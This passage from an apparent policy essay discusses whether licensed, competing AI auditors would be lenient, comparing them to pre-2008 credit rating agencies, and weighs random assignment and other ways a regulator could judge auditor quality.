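In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl expects competition to have the opposite effect. He compares licensed auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI developers to choose auditors who are quick, cheap and no stricter than the law requires.

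Catastrophes are rare, which supports Scholl's objection. If an auditor approved 20 models and none caused a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the risk per model would still be about 14%. The government would have trouble distinguishing a careful auditor from a careless one by results alone. It would have to inspect the audits themselves, as US regulators do with audits of company accounts.

Random assignment of auditors would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve auditing methods. A regulator could keep some competition by assigning more work to auditors whose earlier findings had held up on re-examination. It could also favor auditors who found harms missing from the developer's forecast.

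The bill's audit standard, like California's reporting law, concerns catastrophic risk from the most capable models. Even a well-designed licensing system would therefore leave most unmodelled harm, including the evictions, unexamined.
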